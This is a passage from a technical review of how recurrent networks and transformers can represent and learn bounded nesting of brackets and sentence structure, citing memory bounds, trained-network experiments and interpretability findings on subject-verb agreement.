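The stack operations work as before because they copy the contents of a slot regardless of what the entries mean. This code saves space only when there are at least 12 types of bracket. With four types, it uses five units per slot instead of four.

Svete and colleagues point out that the opposites aren't strictly necessary. The network could instead use a weight of 1 where the target code has a 1, a weight of −1 where it has a 0, and a suitable constant for each type. The score is then minus the number of positions where the two codes differ. With the all-zero code reserved for an empty slot, their simple RNN needs 2m⌈log(k + 1)⌉ units.

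### From 10²⁰ units to 150

Hewitt and colleagues illustrate the saving with 100,000 types of bracket and a depth limit of 3. Their LSTM needs

3 × 3 × 17 − 3 = 150 units

compared with 10²⁰ for the direct method. To cover Karlsson's maximum of degree 3, however, a network needs m = 4.

| Construction | Units for m = 3 | Units for m = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| One unit per state and symbol | 10²⁰ | 10²⁵ |
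| Simple RNN, one position per type | 600,000 | 800,000 |
| LSTM, one position per type | 300,000 | 400,000 |
| Simple RNN, shorter code | 300 | 400 |
| LSTM, shorter code | 150 | 200 |
| Simple RNN of Svete and colleagues | 102 | 136 |

The correction from 150 to 200 units makes no practical difference. The machine has about 10¹⁵ states, fewer than the kᵐ⁺¹ or so that Hewitt and colleagues use to get the figure of 10²⁰. The direct method still needs about 10²⁰ units, because it has a separate unit for each state paired with each of the 100,000 opening brackets (and twice as many if closing brackets count too).

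The number of units measures the network's memory, not its total size. The LSTM with 150 units calculates a score for each of the 100,000 opening brackets, the 100,000 closing brackets and the end marker. Each score uses 150 weights, so the output alone needs about 30 million weights.

### Why no network can do much better

Hewitt and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the memory needed. Their proof applies to any system that reads one symbol at a time and stores d numbers of p bits each, however complicated its calculations are.

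1. Consider all strings of m opening brackets. There are k choices for each bracket, so there are kᵐ such strings.
2. The memory can be in at most 2 to the power dp different states. If this is less than kᵐ, two different strings must leave it in the same state.
3. Now add the closing brackets that complete the first string. The result is legal. After the second string, the same closing brackets are illegal, because at least one has the wrong type.
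4. Since the memory was in the same state after both strings, it gives the same probabilities to everything that follows. It must therefore accept both continuations or reject both, and either is a mistake.

So 2 to the power dp must be at least kᵐ, which means that

d ≥ m log k / p

For two types of bracket and a depth of 2, the strings are ((, ([, [( and [[. A memory with only three states would have to use the same state for two of them. If (( and ([ shared a state, that state wouldn't determine whether a round or a square bracket should close next.

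Both the lower limit and the size of the constructions grow in proportion to m log k, so the constructions are optimal in that sense, but the actual numbers can differ widely. For 100,000 types and a depth of 3, the memory needs at least 49.8 bits, which would take 50 units holding one bit each or two units holding 32 bits each. The LSTM uses 150 units because each unit's cell state only ever takes a few values, leaving nearly all of its precision unused.

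### Words don't say whether to push or pop

Both constructions choose whether to push or pop from the current symbol alone. This works for brackets because an opening bracket always means push and a closing bracket always means pop. Many English words can require either operation. In "The dog bit the cat", "bit" is a verb and closes the dependency that "dog" opened. In "The bit the dog chewed broke", it is a noun and opens a new dependency. If each word is one symbol, neither construction can pop at "bit" in the first sentence and push it in the second.

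Nouns cause the same problem even though their part of speech doesn't change. "Cat" needs a verb in "The rat the cat chased died", but not in "The rat chased the cat", where it is an object. To use a stack correctly, the network must first work out each word's role from the context. *The Unreasonable Syntactic Expressivity of RNNs* similarly notes that a network could easily keep track of phrases if the text marked where each one began and ended, but ordinary text contains only the words.

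Hewitt and colleagues connect brackets to other languages through a theorem that Chomsky and Marcel-Paul Schützenberger published in 1959. By this theorem, any context-free language can be constructed from correctly nested brackets. The construction starts with Dyck-k, keeps only the strings that also belong to some finite-state language, and then replaces each bracket with ordinary symbols or with nothing. The last step can remove the information that the stack needs, because two different bracket strings may become the same sentence. A network that receives only the sentence then has to recover the brackets.

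When two bracket strings give the same sentence, the sentence is ambiguous. The blog post's example is "natural language processing", which could mean the processing of natural language or language processing that is natural. A string in Dyck-(k,m) has only one structure, so one stack is enough, but a reader of English may have to keep several possibilities open or revise an early choice. In "The canoe floated down the river sank", a network that took "floated" as the main verb would pop "canoe" from its stack, leaving nothing to match with "sank".

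Keeping several stacks takes more memory. Schuler and colleagues' parser, for example, kept up to 2,000 analyses at once. If a stack of four items takes 200 units, 2,000 separate stacks would take 400,000. A network might store the alternatives more efficiently, since many of them share parts, but the proof doesn't cover this.

The threshold also makes the task easier than language modelling, because the network only has to separate legal symbols from illegal ones, while a language model also has to estimate how likely each legal word is. Svete and colleagues prove that exact probabilities can require far more units. The network calculates every word's score from the same d numbers, so with 150 units it can't give 100,000 words an independent set of scores for every possible stack. In the worst case, the number of units must grow in proportion to the vocabulary. Real word probabilities have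 many regularities, so the worst case may not apply to English, but the figure of 150 units doesn't account for estimating those probabilities.

### The same saving without nesting

Svete and colleagues proved that recurrent networks can store a wider class of memories as compactly as a bounded stack. Compact storage is therefore not unique to nested structure. If it were, it might explain why these networks handle syntax well. Each memory in the class has m slots. Each new symbol may move the contents of the slots in one of a few fixed ways, and may then fill some slots and empty others. A bounded stack is one such memory, with one kind of movement for opening brackets and another for closing brackets.

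A recurrent network can also implement an n-gram model, which predicts the next word from the last n − 1 words and ignores everything earlier, so it has no representation of nesting. The network stores those words in n − 1 slots. At each new word, it moves every stored word down one slot, writes the new word into the first slot and drops the oldest. This takes (n − 1)⌈log(v + 1)⌉ units for a vocabulary of v words, provided that the network can calculate the model's probabilities from the stored words in the usual way. For three stored words and a vocabulary of 100,000, that is 51 units, half as many as Svete and colleagues need for a stack of three items.

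Svete and colleagues conclude that the design of a recurrent network doesn't bias it towards hierarchical languages. They add that their result doesn't mean such networks are worse at hierarchical languages than at others. So in the argument from limited memory, the small size of a bounded stack can't by itself explain why a network would learn syntax instead of word sequences, because a record of the last few words is just as small.

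Nesting must have some limit, but a bounded stack would still need few units if people could follow sentences several times deeper than they can. With 100,000 types of bracket, each further level of depth adds 50 units to the LSTM. An LSTM with 1,000 units could therefore hold a stack of 20 items, which is enough for embedding degree 19.

Hewitt and colleagues also chose all the weights by hand. Weiss and colleagues doubt that training would find the finely balanced weights in proofs that pack a whole stack into one number. They consider the LSTM's counters easier to learn, because the gates only have to be fully open or fully closed. The gates in the LSTM stack work the same way, which may make the stack easier to learn, but they also have to be coordinated across all the slots. Training adjusts the weights only to improve the network's predictions, and a stack would improve them little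 if the network can predict most verbs from the last few words.

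## What trained recurrent models do with nested sentences

The proof by Hewitt and colleagues leaves open whether training would produce a compact bounded stack or something simpler that predicts the next word nearly as well. Researchers have studied this by training networks on artificial languages, whose nesting they can control, and on ordinary text.

In the classic early work, Jeffrey Elman (1991) trained a simple RNN to predict the next word in sentences from a small invented grammar with relative clauses. According to *Can RNNs learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb Agreements?* (Lakretz, Crabbé and colleagues, 2021), simple RNNs then had trouble with context-free languages. LSTMs later learned some of these languages, such as strings of a's followed by equally many b's, but a network needs only a counter to handle that language.

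Matching a single type of bracket also needs only a counter. *Can Recurrent Neural Networks Learn Nested Recursion?* (Bernardy, 2018) found that every network tested could learn it with over 99 per cent accuracy. Bernardy then used five types, so a network had to store the type of each open bracket. The training set had about 100,000 random strings of ten brackets, nested no more than five deep (embedding degree 4). The score was the proportion of closing brackets for which the network gave the right type the highest probability. Guessing would score 20 per cent.

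One test used longer strings, in which the last bracket could close the first one, 17 places earlier. The LSTM's accuracy never fell below 88 per cent, but the GRU, a simpler gated network, did hardly better than guessing on the last bracket. Another test put five extra pairs of brackets around a familiar string, which raised the maximum depth to ten. The standard networks did much better than guessing but were far from perfect, while a network that Bernardy had built around an explicit stack made no mistakes.

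Bernardy's standard networks had 40 or 160 units per layer. Hewitt and colleagues' construction lets an LSTM with 50 units hold a stack of ten brackets of five types. The larger LSTM therefore had enough capacity for deeper strings but did not learn to use it when trained on shallow ones.

### Longer strings at the same depth

Hewitt and colleagues trained LSTMs of exactly the size their theorem requires, with depth limits of 3 and 5. The last two columns are percentages, apparently for the limit of 5.

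| Types of bracket | Units, depth 3 | Units, depth 5 | Possible stacks seen in training | Test stacks seen in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 8 | 24 | 40 | 100 | 100 |
| 32 | 42 | 70 | 15 | 58 |
| 128 | 60 | 100 | 0.03 | 31 |

(For the 0.03 per cent, the paper's text has 0.3 per cent. But there are over 34 billion possible stacks, and 20 million training symbols can't cover that many of them.)

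The test strings were up to twice as long as the longest training strings. After training on 20 million symbols, all eight kinds of network had an error rate below one in 10,000 when closing brackets. Most brackets close soon after they open, so Hewitt and colleagues averaged the score over distances to keep these easy cases from dominating it.

With 128 types, more than two-thirds of the stacks in the test were new to the network. A network that had memorised each stack as a separate state would have failed on them. Hewitt and colleagues suspect the networks perform something like stack operations, but did not examine the networks' internals to check.

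The training conditions were favourable. Hewitt and colleagues chose the lengths so that the longest training strings would, on average, fill and empty the stack at least three times. Ordinary text offers much less practice. No test string was deeper than the training strings, and every bracket showed whether to push or pop.

Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020), in *On the Practical Ability of Recurrent Neural Networks to Recognize Hierarchical Languages*, compared training with and without a limit on nesting depth. Their LSTMs had 4 to 256 units per layer and learned from 10,000 strings of at most 50 brackets. A string counted as correct only if the network identified exactly which symbols could come next at every position. The table gives the percentage of correct strings.

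| Length and depth of test strings | 2 types | 3 types | 4 types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 50, no depth limit | 99.5 | 97.3 | 97.8 |
| 52 to 100, no depth limit | 75.1 | 54.0 | 50.7 |
| Up to 50, depth at most 10 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| 52 to 100, depth at most 10 | 99.6 | 96.3 | 95.1 |
| 102 to 150, depth at most 10 | 96.0 | 89.5 | 87.0 |

These are averages over the best five of about 56 combinations of network size and training settings, so a typical network would do worse. Longer strings are harder mostly because they can nest more deeply. Accuracy drops sharply on them when nesting depth is unlimited, but when it is limited, networks can handle strings three times as long as any they have seen with only a modest loss.

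Bhattamishra and colleagues use this result to argue for a claim close to step 6, that bounded nesting may help explain why LSTMs handle natural language well. But the limit in their experiment was ten open brackets, or embedding degree 9, which is far beyond what anyone can follow. The result shows that a network benefits from some limit, but not that a limit as low as the human one has any particular benefit.

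Bhattamishra and colleagues also looked for the stack inside the network. A small additional network could read the current depth from a trained LSTM's cell state with perfect accuracy, but the LSTM would need only a counter for that. Other classifiers could recover the individual brackets on the stack, even in strings longer than those in training, which is better evidence of a real stack. However, the researchers trained these classifiers together with the LSTM, so the extra task may have caused the LSTM to store the stack in a readable form.

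### Deeper nesting than in training

Bhattamishra and colleagues trained networks on bracket strings up to 15 deep and tested them on depths from 16 to 20. Accuracy fell gradually. A stack with exactly 15 slots should fail on every string of depth 16 because it has no slot for the sixteenth open bracket, so the networks had evidently learned something with a less definite limit.

Lakretz, Crabbé and their colleagues tested depth and distance separately, using an artificial language closer to English. Its sentences consist of nouns, verbs and filler words that resemble adjectives. Each verb must agree with its noun in number. One probability controls how often a sentence contains another sentence in its middle, and a second controls the number of filler words. More filler puts more words between a noun and its verb without adding nesting.

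Six kinds of recurrent network, including two with an added stack, were trained on sets of a million words each. The most deeply nested sets had up to five subject–verb pairs in a sentence, which is degree 4. All six kinds could handle longer dependencies than they had seen in training, at least in sentences with little nesting. For example, an LSTM trained with at most 16 filler words between a noun and its verb could still make them agree across 32. None could reliably handle deeper nesting than in training, although the LSTM with an added stack was almost perfect up to the training depth.

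The networks with an added stack failed, which shows that extra memory is not enough. A network also has to learn a rule for using the memory that works at every depth. Bernardy's stack network learned such a rule, but its design allowed it to do little except push, pop or leave the stack unchanged.

In deeply nested sentences, the LSTMs did best on the innermost and outermost verbs and worst on the ones in between. Human readers have similar trouble with the middle verb in the missing-verb illusion. Lakretz and colleagues call the resemblance striking and compare the pattern to memory for lists, where people remember the first and last items best.

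One LSTM kept much of this information in a single unit. When the researchers fixed that unit's activity at zero, the network's accuracy fell to about chance on several of the outer verbs with singular subjects. In sentences with three nouns, the unit carried the grammatical number of all three. The latest noun had the largest effect on its activity, and the earlier nouns had smaller effects that became visible again when their verbs were due.

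This resembles the 1992 proof, in which a whole stack is packed into one number. In both cases, small differences are easy to lose. With 12 filler words between the nouns and verbs, the unit no longer kept the first noun's grammatical number clearly separate, even in sentences with only two nouns. Both the depth and the amount of filler were within the training range.

### Two units that remember number

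Artificial languages show what networks can learn when nesting is common. For ordinary text, researchers mostly use the subject–verb agreement test, which became standard after *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (2016) by Tal Linzen, Emmanuel Dupoux and Yoav Goldberg. They chose agreement because any number of words can separate a subject from its verb, so a model with access to only the last few words can't always get it right.

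Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, used this test to study how one English LSTM stores grammatical number. The network had 1,300 units in two layers and was trained to predict the next word of Wikipedia text. The researchers switched off one unit at a time and measured how often the network still gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one. Switching off one unit sharply reduced accuracy for plural subjects, and switching off another did so for singular subjects. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with a dash where it fell by less than ten points.

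| Test | Whole network | Without the plural unit | Without the singular unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boys greet | 100 | – | – |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| The boys near Pat greet | 68.9 | 39.9 | – |
| Linzen's sentences from real text | 93.9 | 75.3 | – |

The two units use the LSTM's gates much as the hand-built stack does. The input gate opens at the subject, and the subject's grammatical number enters the cell state. The input gate then closes, so the number of "car" can't replace that of "boys", and the forget gate stays near 1, which preserves the stored number until the verb.

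Another unit appears to control these gates. Its activity rises from the subject to the main verb and then drops abruptly, even when a relative clause with its own verb comes between them. Its connections to the two number units are exceptionally strong, and they hold the forget gates open and the input gates shut until the main verb appears. Lakretz and colleagues call it a syntax unit and conclude that the network's success with agreement can't be entirely due to superficial tricks.

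They could also calculate the number of unfinished phrases at each word quite accurately from the network's activity (R² = 0.85). A stack would contain this information, but again, so would a counter.

Other units also encode grammatical number, including ten that the researchers identified individually. These short-range units store only the number of the latest noun. They are enough for "The boys greet", which explains why losing either long-range unit does no harm there. However, they switch to singular at "car".

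### Why the inner verb should go wrong

The long-range mechanism works like a stack with a single slot. Once the slot holds the main subject's grammatical number, the input gate stays closed until the main verb, so the mechanism can't store the number of a nested clause's subject. Only the short-range units can store that number, and they lose it at the next noun.

In "The boys that the father near the cars watches know the farmers", this leads to a definite prediction:

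| After reading | Long-range units | Short-range units | Numbers a stack would hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| boys | plural | plural | plural |
| father | plural | singular | plural, singular |
| cars | plural | plural | plural, singular |

The next verb must be singular to agree with "father", but both kinds of unit encode a plural. The network should therefore assign "watch" a higher probability than "watches" and do worse than chance. It should still get "know" right, although that verb is further from its subject. Without "near the cars", the short-range units still encode a singular at the inner verb, so the network should make fewer mistakes.

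The two long-range units, one singular and one plural, can't reliably store two grammatical numbers at once. They inhibit each other, so only one tends to stay active. Even if both were active, nothing would show which number belonged to which verb.

### Italian networks and Italian readers

Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, tested this prediction in Italian. They used an existing LSTM that had the same design as the English one and had been trained on 80 million words of Wikipedia, and they trained 19 more from different random starting weights. Memory for grammatical number again depended on very few units. When the subject was plural and the noun after it was singular, removing two units reduced average accuracy to chance. The networks developed a similar mechanism for gender.

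The experiment used four kinds of sentence, which the researchers varied by making the nouns singular or plural:

- **Successive, short:** The son says that the boy loves...
- **Successive, long:** The son says that the friend next to the boy knows...
- **Nested, short:** The son that the boy observes avoids...
- **Nested, long:** The son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids...

In the successive sentences, the first verb comes before the second subject, so one slot is enough. In both kinds of nested sentence, the reader has to hold the first subject in memory while processing the inner clause.

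Sixty-one Italian psychology students read the same kinds of sentence on a screen, one word every half second, and had to press a key as soon as they noticed a mistake. Each student read 540 sentences. A third had a verb that didn't agree in number with its subject, a third were correct, and the rest were fillers, many of them with other kinds of mistake. Students made an error when they missed a verb with the wrong number, and the networks made one when they gave the wrong verb form the higher probability.

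The table summarises the results for sentences whose two subjects differed in number.

| Sentence and verb | Networks | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Successive, second verb | almost no errors | few errors |
| Nested short, outer verb | better than chance | fewer errors than on the inner verb |
| Nested short, inner verb | many errors, but better than chance | more errors than on the outer verb |
| Nested long, outer verb | better than chance | fewer errors than on the inner verb |
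| Nested long, inner verb | worse than chance | slightly better than chance (p = 0.028) |

The networks behaved as predicted. Surprisingly, the students also had more trouble with the inner verb, even though the outer verb is always further from its subject. But lengthening the inner dependency greatly increased the networks' errors, while it did not significantly increase the effect of conflicting grammatical numbers on the students' errors.

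The contrast on the last row should not carry too much weight. The students' advantage over chance was small, and missing a mistake is not the same as predicting the wrong word. The students also had 40 practice sentences in each session and heard after every sentence whether they had been right, while the networks had no preparation for the task. (Andrew Lampinen's later reanalysis of the human data takes up this difference.)

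Lakretz and colleagues argue that the networks did not fail for lack of data. The networks trained on 80 million words, and the researchers estimate that children hear fewer than 30 million in their first three years. But the students were 23 years old on average. At up to 10 million words a year, they could have heard about 230 million, and they had also spent years reading.

A sentence like "The son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids..." has embedding degree 1. It requires remembering only two subjects at once, two fewer than in the deepest sentences Karlsson found. A limit on human memory therefore can't account for the networks' failure. If training had produced a bounded stack with room for two subjects, the networks could have handled such sentences.

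Lakretz and colleagues suggest that networks and people may differ only in degree, with networks able to track one long dependency at a time and people two. That is possible, but the networks would then have a lower limit than people. They would do well on ordinary text because it seldom has two long dependencies open at once, regardless of the maximum depth people can manage.

*Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2022), a study mainly about transformers, also tested the English LSTM on similar sentences. The LSTM did worse than chance on the inner verb when the inner subject differed in number from both of the other nouns, as in the example about the boys, the father and the cars. But the one-slot account does not predict its pattern of errors in the short nested sentences. There, it made more errors on the outer verb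 than on the inner one, and its error rate on the outer verb was above 20 per cent even when both nouns had the same number. Confusing two subjects with the same number can't cause an error, so something else about these sentences must have caused these errors.

### A stack, a few units or surface patterns

At least three hypotheses, each with different predictions, could explain why recurrent networks handle ordinary syntax well. The networks may have learned a bounded stack, they may rely on a few special units, or they may have learned which words tend to appear together in text with few nested clauses.

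| Test | Bounded stack | A few special units | Surface patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long dependency with an attractor | correct | correct | often wrong |
| Two long dependencies, one inside the other | both correct | only the outer one correct | depends on nearby words |
| Different words, same structure | little change | little change | may change a lot |
| Switching off one unit | affects one level of nesting | disrupts most long dependencies | little effect |

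The bracket experiments are the best evidence for a learned stack. LSTMs of the size the theory requires handled stacks they had never seen, as long as the depth stayed within the training range. In natural language, the Italian results are strong evidence against a learned stack, because a stack that can store "son" and "girl" when the verb follows immediately should also be able to store them for three more words.

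Special units explain more of the natural-language results. Researchers first located the units, then predicted which verb the network would get wrong, and then found those errors in a different language. This supports the explanation more strongly than if it had been devised after the errors were found. However, the evidence covers only number and gender, and a network could use other mechanisms to track which noun goes with which verb.

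*Can RNNs trained on harder subject-verb agreement instances still perform well* (2020) concludes that recurrent networks tend to learn superficial rules of thumb from their training data, such as making the verb agree with the most recent noun, instead of the actual syntactic rules. The English LSTM's accuracy also depends somewhat on particular words. Replacing "the car" with "Pat" in "The boys near the car greet" lowers accuracy from 92 to 69 per cent, although the structure is unchanged and a network with a proper stack should be unaffected.

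No single rule of this kind fits all the results. Agreeing with the most recent noun would always give the wrong verb in "The boys near the car greet", but the network is right 92 per cent of the time. Agreeing with the first noun would work there, but it would fail in the successive sentences whenever the two subjects differ in number, and the Italian networks made almost no errors on those. They must have discarded the first subject's number after its verb and stored the second subject's instead.

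The most plausible account combines the last two explanations. The networks have a well-protected memory for the grammatical number of a distant subject, which responds to sentence structure, and a cruder memory that follows the latest noun. Together these are enough for most ordinary text, because few clauses have another clause in the middle. In many of those that do, no noun comes between the inner subject and its verb, or all the nouns have the same number. The remaining cases are so rare that getting them wrong adds little to a network's total error.

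This changes what we can conclude in step 6. Shallow nesting may well help recurrent networks, but mainly because text so rarely requires two long dependencies at once, not because people can't go beyond degree 2 or 3. Work with artificial languages by Lakretz, Crabbé and their colleagues supports this. Networks that saw deeper nesting in training could handle deeper nesting afterwards, so a network's limit depends at least partly on its training text.

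## Bounded nesting in transformers and state-space models

Most current language models are transformers. Some newer ones, such as Jamba, alternate attention with state-space layers, which are recurrent but simpler than an LSTM. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for every word it has read, so it doesn't have to store a stack in a fixed-size state. If a limit on nesting makes syntax easy for transformers too, the limit can't explain why recurrent networks in particular do well.

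At each position in the text, an attention head scores every position it can attend to, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the information stored at those positions. Many proofs use a simplified version, hard attention, in which the head takes information only from the position with the highest score. A transformer repeats this process in a fixed number of layers, however long the text is.

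### Unlimited nesting and hard attention

Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that no transformer with hard attention can recognise correctly nested brackets of unlimited depth, even with one type of bracket. The proof builds strings that the transformer must get wrong:

1. Make the first fifth of a long string opening brackets and the last fifth closing brackets.
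2. Fix a few more brackets, choosing the ones that attract the highest scores. The heads then look at these and ignore nearly all the others. Hahn shows how to continue layer by layer until the output depends on at most c of the brackets that are still free, where c doesn't grow with the length of the string.
3. The free brackets can still make the whole string balanced or unbalanced, because the brackets from step 1 leave enough room to make up for those fixed in step 2.
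4. If the string is long enough, the output ignores most of the free brackets. Changing one of them unbalances a balanced string, but the transformer gives both strings the same answer.

Chiang and Cholak (2022) explain in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* that soft attention, the ordinary weighted average, limits a transformer's confidence. If a single symbol decides whether a string belongs to a language, the transformer's decision gets closer to a coin toss as strings get longer. With layer normalisation, which real transformers use to rescale each list of numbers to a standard size, Chiang and Cholak could make the decisions as confident as they liked on two simple test languages.

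Hahn found the limits surprising given how well transformers handle text, and suggested that models too weak for the usual formal languages may still approximate natural language well. In *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021) offer the narrower explanation that natural language has little deep nesting. They prove that transformers can handle Dyck-(k,m), the language of correctly nested brackets of k types with at most m open at once.

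The two results don't conflict, because Hahn's proof doesn't apply when depth is limited. Step 1 of the proof alone would exceed any fixed depth limit in a long enough string. Hahn also notes that the method doesn't work on languages where a few symbols, placed anywhere, can rule a string out. Dyck-(k,m) is such a language, because m + 1 opening brackets in a row rule a string out.

### Matching brackets layer by layer

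The first of Yao and colleagues' two constructions removes matching pairs of brackets from the inside out. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) works through it for one type of bracket and a nesting limit of two, using the string (())(()()). Each position stores whether its bracket has been matched. The table shows the brackets that are still unmatched.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
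|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | ( | ( | ) | ) | ( | ( | ) | ( | ) | ) |
| After layer 1 | ( | | | ) | ( | | | | | ) |
| After layer 2 | | | | | | | | | | |

In the first layer, each bracket attends to its immediate neighbours, and an opening bracket directly followed by a closing one forms a pair. In the second layer, each remaining bracket attends to the nearest unmatched bracket on either side. To search to the left, Yao and colleagues score each position by its number divided by the length of the string, and subtract 1 if its bracket already has a partner. For the bracket at position 10 in a string of length 10, positions 6 to 9 score between −0.4 and −0.1, position 4 scores 0.4 and position 5 scores 0.5. The head therefore attends to position 5, which holds the correct partner.

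A third layer accepts the string if no bracket is left over. It would reject ((())), because two rounds of matching leave the outermost pair unmatched. With several types of bracket, each layer also checks that the types agree. A nesting limit of m requires m + 1 layers, so a sentence of embedding degree 3, with four subjects before the first verb, requires five layers.

This network has to look ahead as well as back, which a model that predicts the next word can't do. For prediction, Yao and colleagues built a second network that needs only two layers, whatever the depth limit. Its first layer counts each opening bracket as +1 and each closing bracket as −1, then averages the values so far to get the current depth divided by the position. After `( [ ]`, for example, the average is 1/3, because the depth is 1 at position 3.

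Layer normalisation then removes the division by position and turns a depth of d into an angle whose tangent is d/(m + 2 − d). For a depth limit of m = 2, depths 0, 1 and 2 become angles of 0, 18 and 45 degrees. The second layer attends to the most recent opening bracket with the same angle. After ( [ ], that is the round bracket, so the legal closing bracket is also round. With a higher limit, the angles are closer together, and the network has to magnify the differences between them by a factor that grows with m².

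In *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020) trained attention networks on brackets without a depth limit and found that they performed about as well as LSTMs, provided that every string began with a start symbol. Yao and colleagues point out that the second layer of these networks often put almost all its attention weight on the bracket at the top of the stack, as in their own construction, though less systematically at greater depths.

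Yao and colleagues claim that their two-layer transformer has a memory advantage over recurrent networks, whose memory must grow with m log k. The transformer stores only about log k numbers per position in each layer, but it does so for every position in the string, so its total memory grows with the length of the text. It keeps every bracket in memory and computes which earlier one matters at the current position.

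### Where fixed precision fails

In both constructions, each number needs more bits as the string gets longer, because the network has to tell all the positions in the string apart. Yao and colleagues prove that networks with their kind of hard attention need these extra bits even when nesting is limited to two levels.

Li and Cotterell (2026) find the same boundary between one and two in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers*. They study transformers that use numbers with a fixed number of bits and have both global heads, which see all the earlier symbols, and local heads, which see only the last few. These transformers can recognise brackets of one type with a nesting limit of one, but not two. The table shows the finite-state machines for these two languages. A state is the number of open brackets, and a dash means that the machine rejects the string.

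| State | Limit 1, reads ( | Limit 1, reads ) | Limit 2, reads ( | Limit 2, reads ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | 1 | – |
| 1 | – | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | | | – | 1 |

With a nesting limit of one, the last bracket determines the machine's state. With a limit of two, the pair () takes the machine from state 0 back to 0 and from state 1 back to 1. After a long run of these pairs, the state depends on whether the last doubled bracket before the run was (( or )). The local heads can't attend that far back. The global heads can detect that both have occurred, but can't always determine which came last. Li and Cotterell prove that these transformers can't recognize any language whose machine has this pattern, in which the same string loops at two states that can reach each other.

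Two open brackets correspond to a sentence of degree 1, such as "The rat the cat chased died". The proof doesn't imply that transformers should fail on this sentence, because it relies on arbitrarily long runs of bracket pairs inside the outer pair, and English sentences are short.

Small changes in the assumptions also reverse the result. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, cite a proof that hard attention can recognise every star-free language if it breaks ties in favour of the most recent position. Star-free languages are the finite-state languages that don't require counting in cycles, such as tracking whether a count is odd or even. They include Dyck-(k,m) for every depth limit m. With this tie-breaking rule, the network can find the nearest bracket without position numbers, so it no longer needs extra bits to store them.

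### Grammars with a limit on height

Brackets leave out most of what a grammar does, such as combining an article and a noun into a phrase. Nandakumar and colleagues therefore analyse grammars whose trees have a fixed height d. They construct a transformer with d attention layers, each assembling phrases one level higher in the tree, followed by 5d + 7 layers that compute which words can come next. An earlier construction by other researchers needed layers in proportion to sentence length, and sentence length can grow exponentially with d. A finite-state machine for the same grammar would need exponentially more states as d grows.

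Experiments by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li suggest that training can produce something similar. According to Nandakumar and colleagues, a 12-layer transformer learned invented grammars almost perfectly, even though they allowed more than 10⁸⁰ sentences of up to 729 symbols. Simple classifiers could also recover the phrase labels from the network's later layers.

The construction is less convincing as a model of English. Its attention heads select tokens by position alone, so every layer needs a separate head for each possible tree shape. A sentence of 20 words has about 1.8 billion binary tree shapes, and many would remain even if a grammar ruled out nearly all of them. Nandakumar and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds aren't tight for real treebanks.

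### Training transformers on brackets

Yao and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on strings of up to 700 brackets and tested them on strings up to twice as long. With eight bracket types and a nesting limit of ten, the transformer passed 95 per cent accuracy on closing brackets with 30 units per layer, while an LSTM needed 50. They also tried sixteen combinations of 2 to 128 bracket types and nesting limits from 3 to 15, with at most 50 units. The transformers scored above 94 per cent on the longer strings in all sixteen.

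The LSTMs fell below 80 per cent on three combinations: 32 types with a limit of 15, and 128 types with a limit of 10 or 15. These are the only three for which the compact LSTM stack of Hewitt and colleagues uses 200 units or more, so the LSTMs may have been too small.

The transformers' success depended on how they represented position. The two standard methods failed on strings longer than those in training, and the only method that worked represented each position as a single number proportional to it. On Wikipedia text, however, that method gave slightly worse predictions of missing words than a standard one.

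In 2026, Altabaa and colleagues tested seven theories about transformers, six of which make predictions about brackets. They trained a four-layer transformer on strings of 8 to 256 bracket pairs, with one or two types of bracket and nesting depth limited to 4, limited to 8 or unlimited. As in Bhattamishra and colleagues' tests, a string counted as correct only if the network made no mistake about which symbols could come next. The network passed if the best of five runs got 90 per cent of new strings right. The researchers' main comparison uses the depth limit of 4.

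For a harder test, they trained networks on strings of 8 to 32 pairs and tested them on strings of up to 256 pairs. They tried 27 combinations of network size and position method, again with five runs each.

| Brackets | Theories predicting success | Trained and tested at the same length | Tested on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 type, limit 4 | 6 of 6 | passed at every length | failed |
| 2 types, limit 4 | 6 of 6 | passed at every length | failed |
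| 1 type, no limit | 3 of 6 | passed up to 64 pairs | one run passed |
| 2 types, no limit | 2 of 6 | passed up to 64 pairs | failed |

At the lengths used in training, the networks passed the tests on both depth-limited languages, as all six theories predicted. The limit clearly helped, but the networks without one didn't do badly. A random string of 64 pairs typically reaches a nesting depth of about 13, far deeper than people can follow.

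On longer strings, all six theories were wrong about the languages with a depth limit. Most of the theories describe what some transformer could do, which training may not find. The only success was with one bracket type and no limit, in one run out of 135. A theory that models attention as counting predicted this difference between one bracket type and two. With one type and no limit, the network only has to detect whether any bracket is open, which it can do by counting opening brackets as +1 and closing brackets as −1 and checking whether the average is zero. With a limit of 4, it must also recognise depth 4, where the average is 0.4 at position 10 but only 0.008 at position 500. This may be why the limit made longer strings harder, though one successful run is weak evidence.

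Yao and colleagues' better results on longer strings are compatible with these failures. Their test strings were twice as long as those in training, whereas Altabaa and colleagues' were eight times as long. They also used a position method that Altabaa and colleagues didn't try, and they scored individual brackets rather than whole strings. A network that is right 99.9 per cent of the time at each position would get only about 60 per cent of strings with 256 pairs of brackets entirely right.

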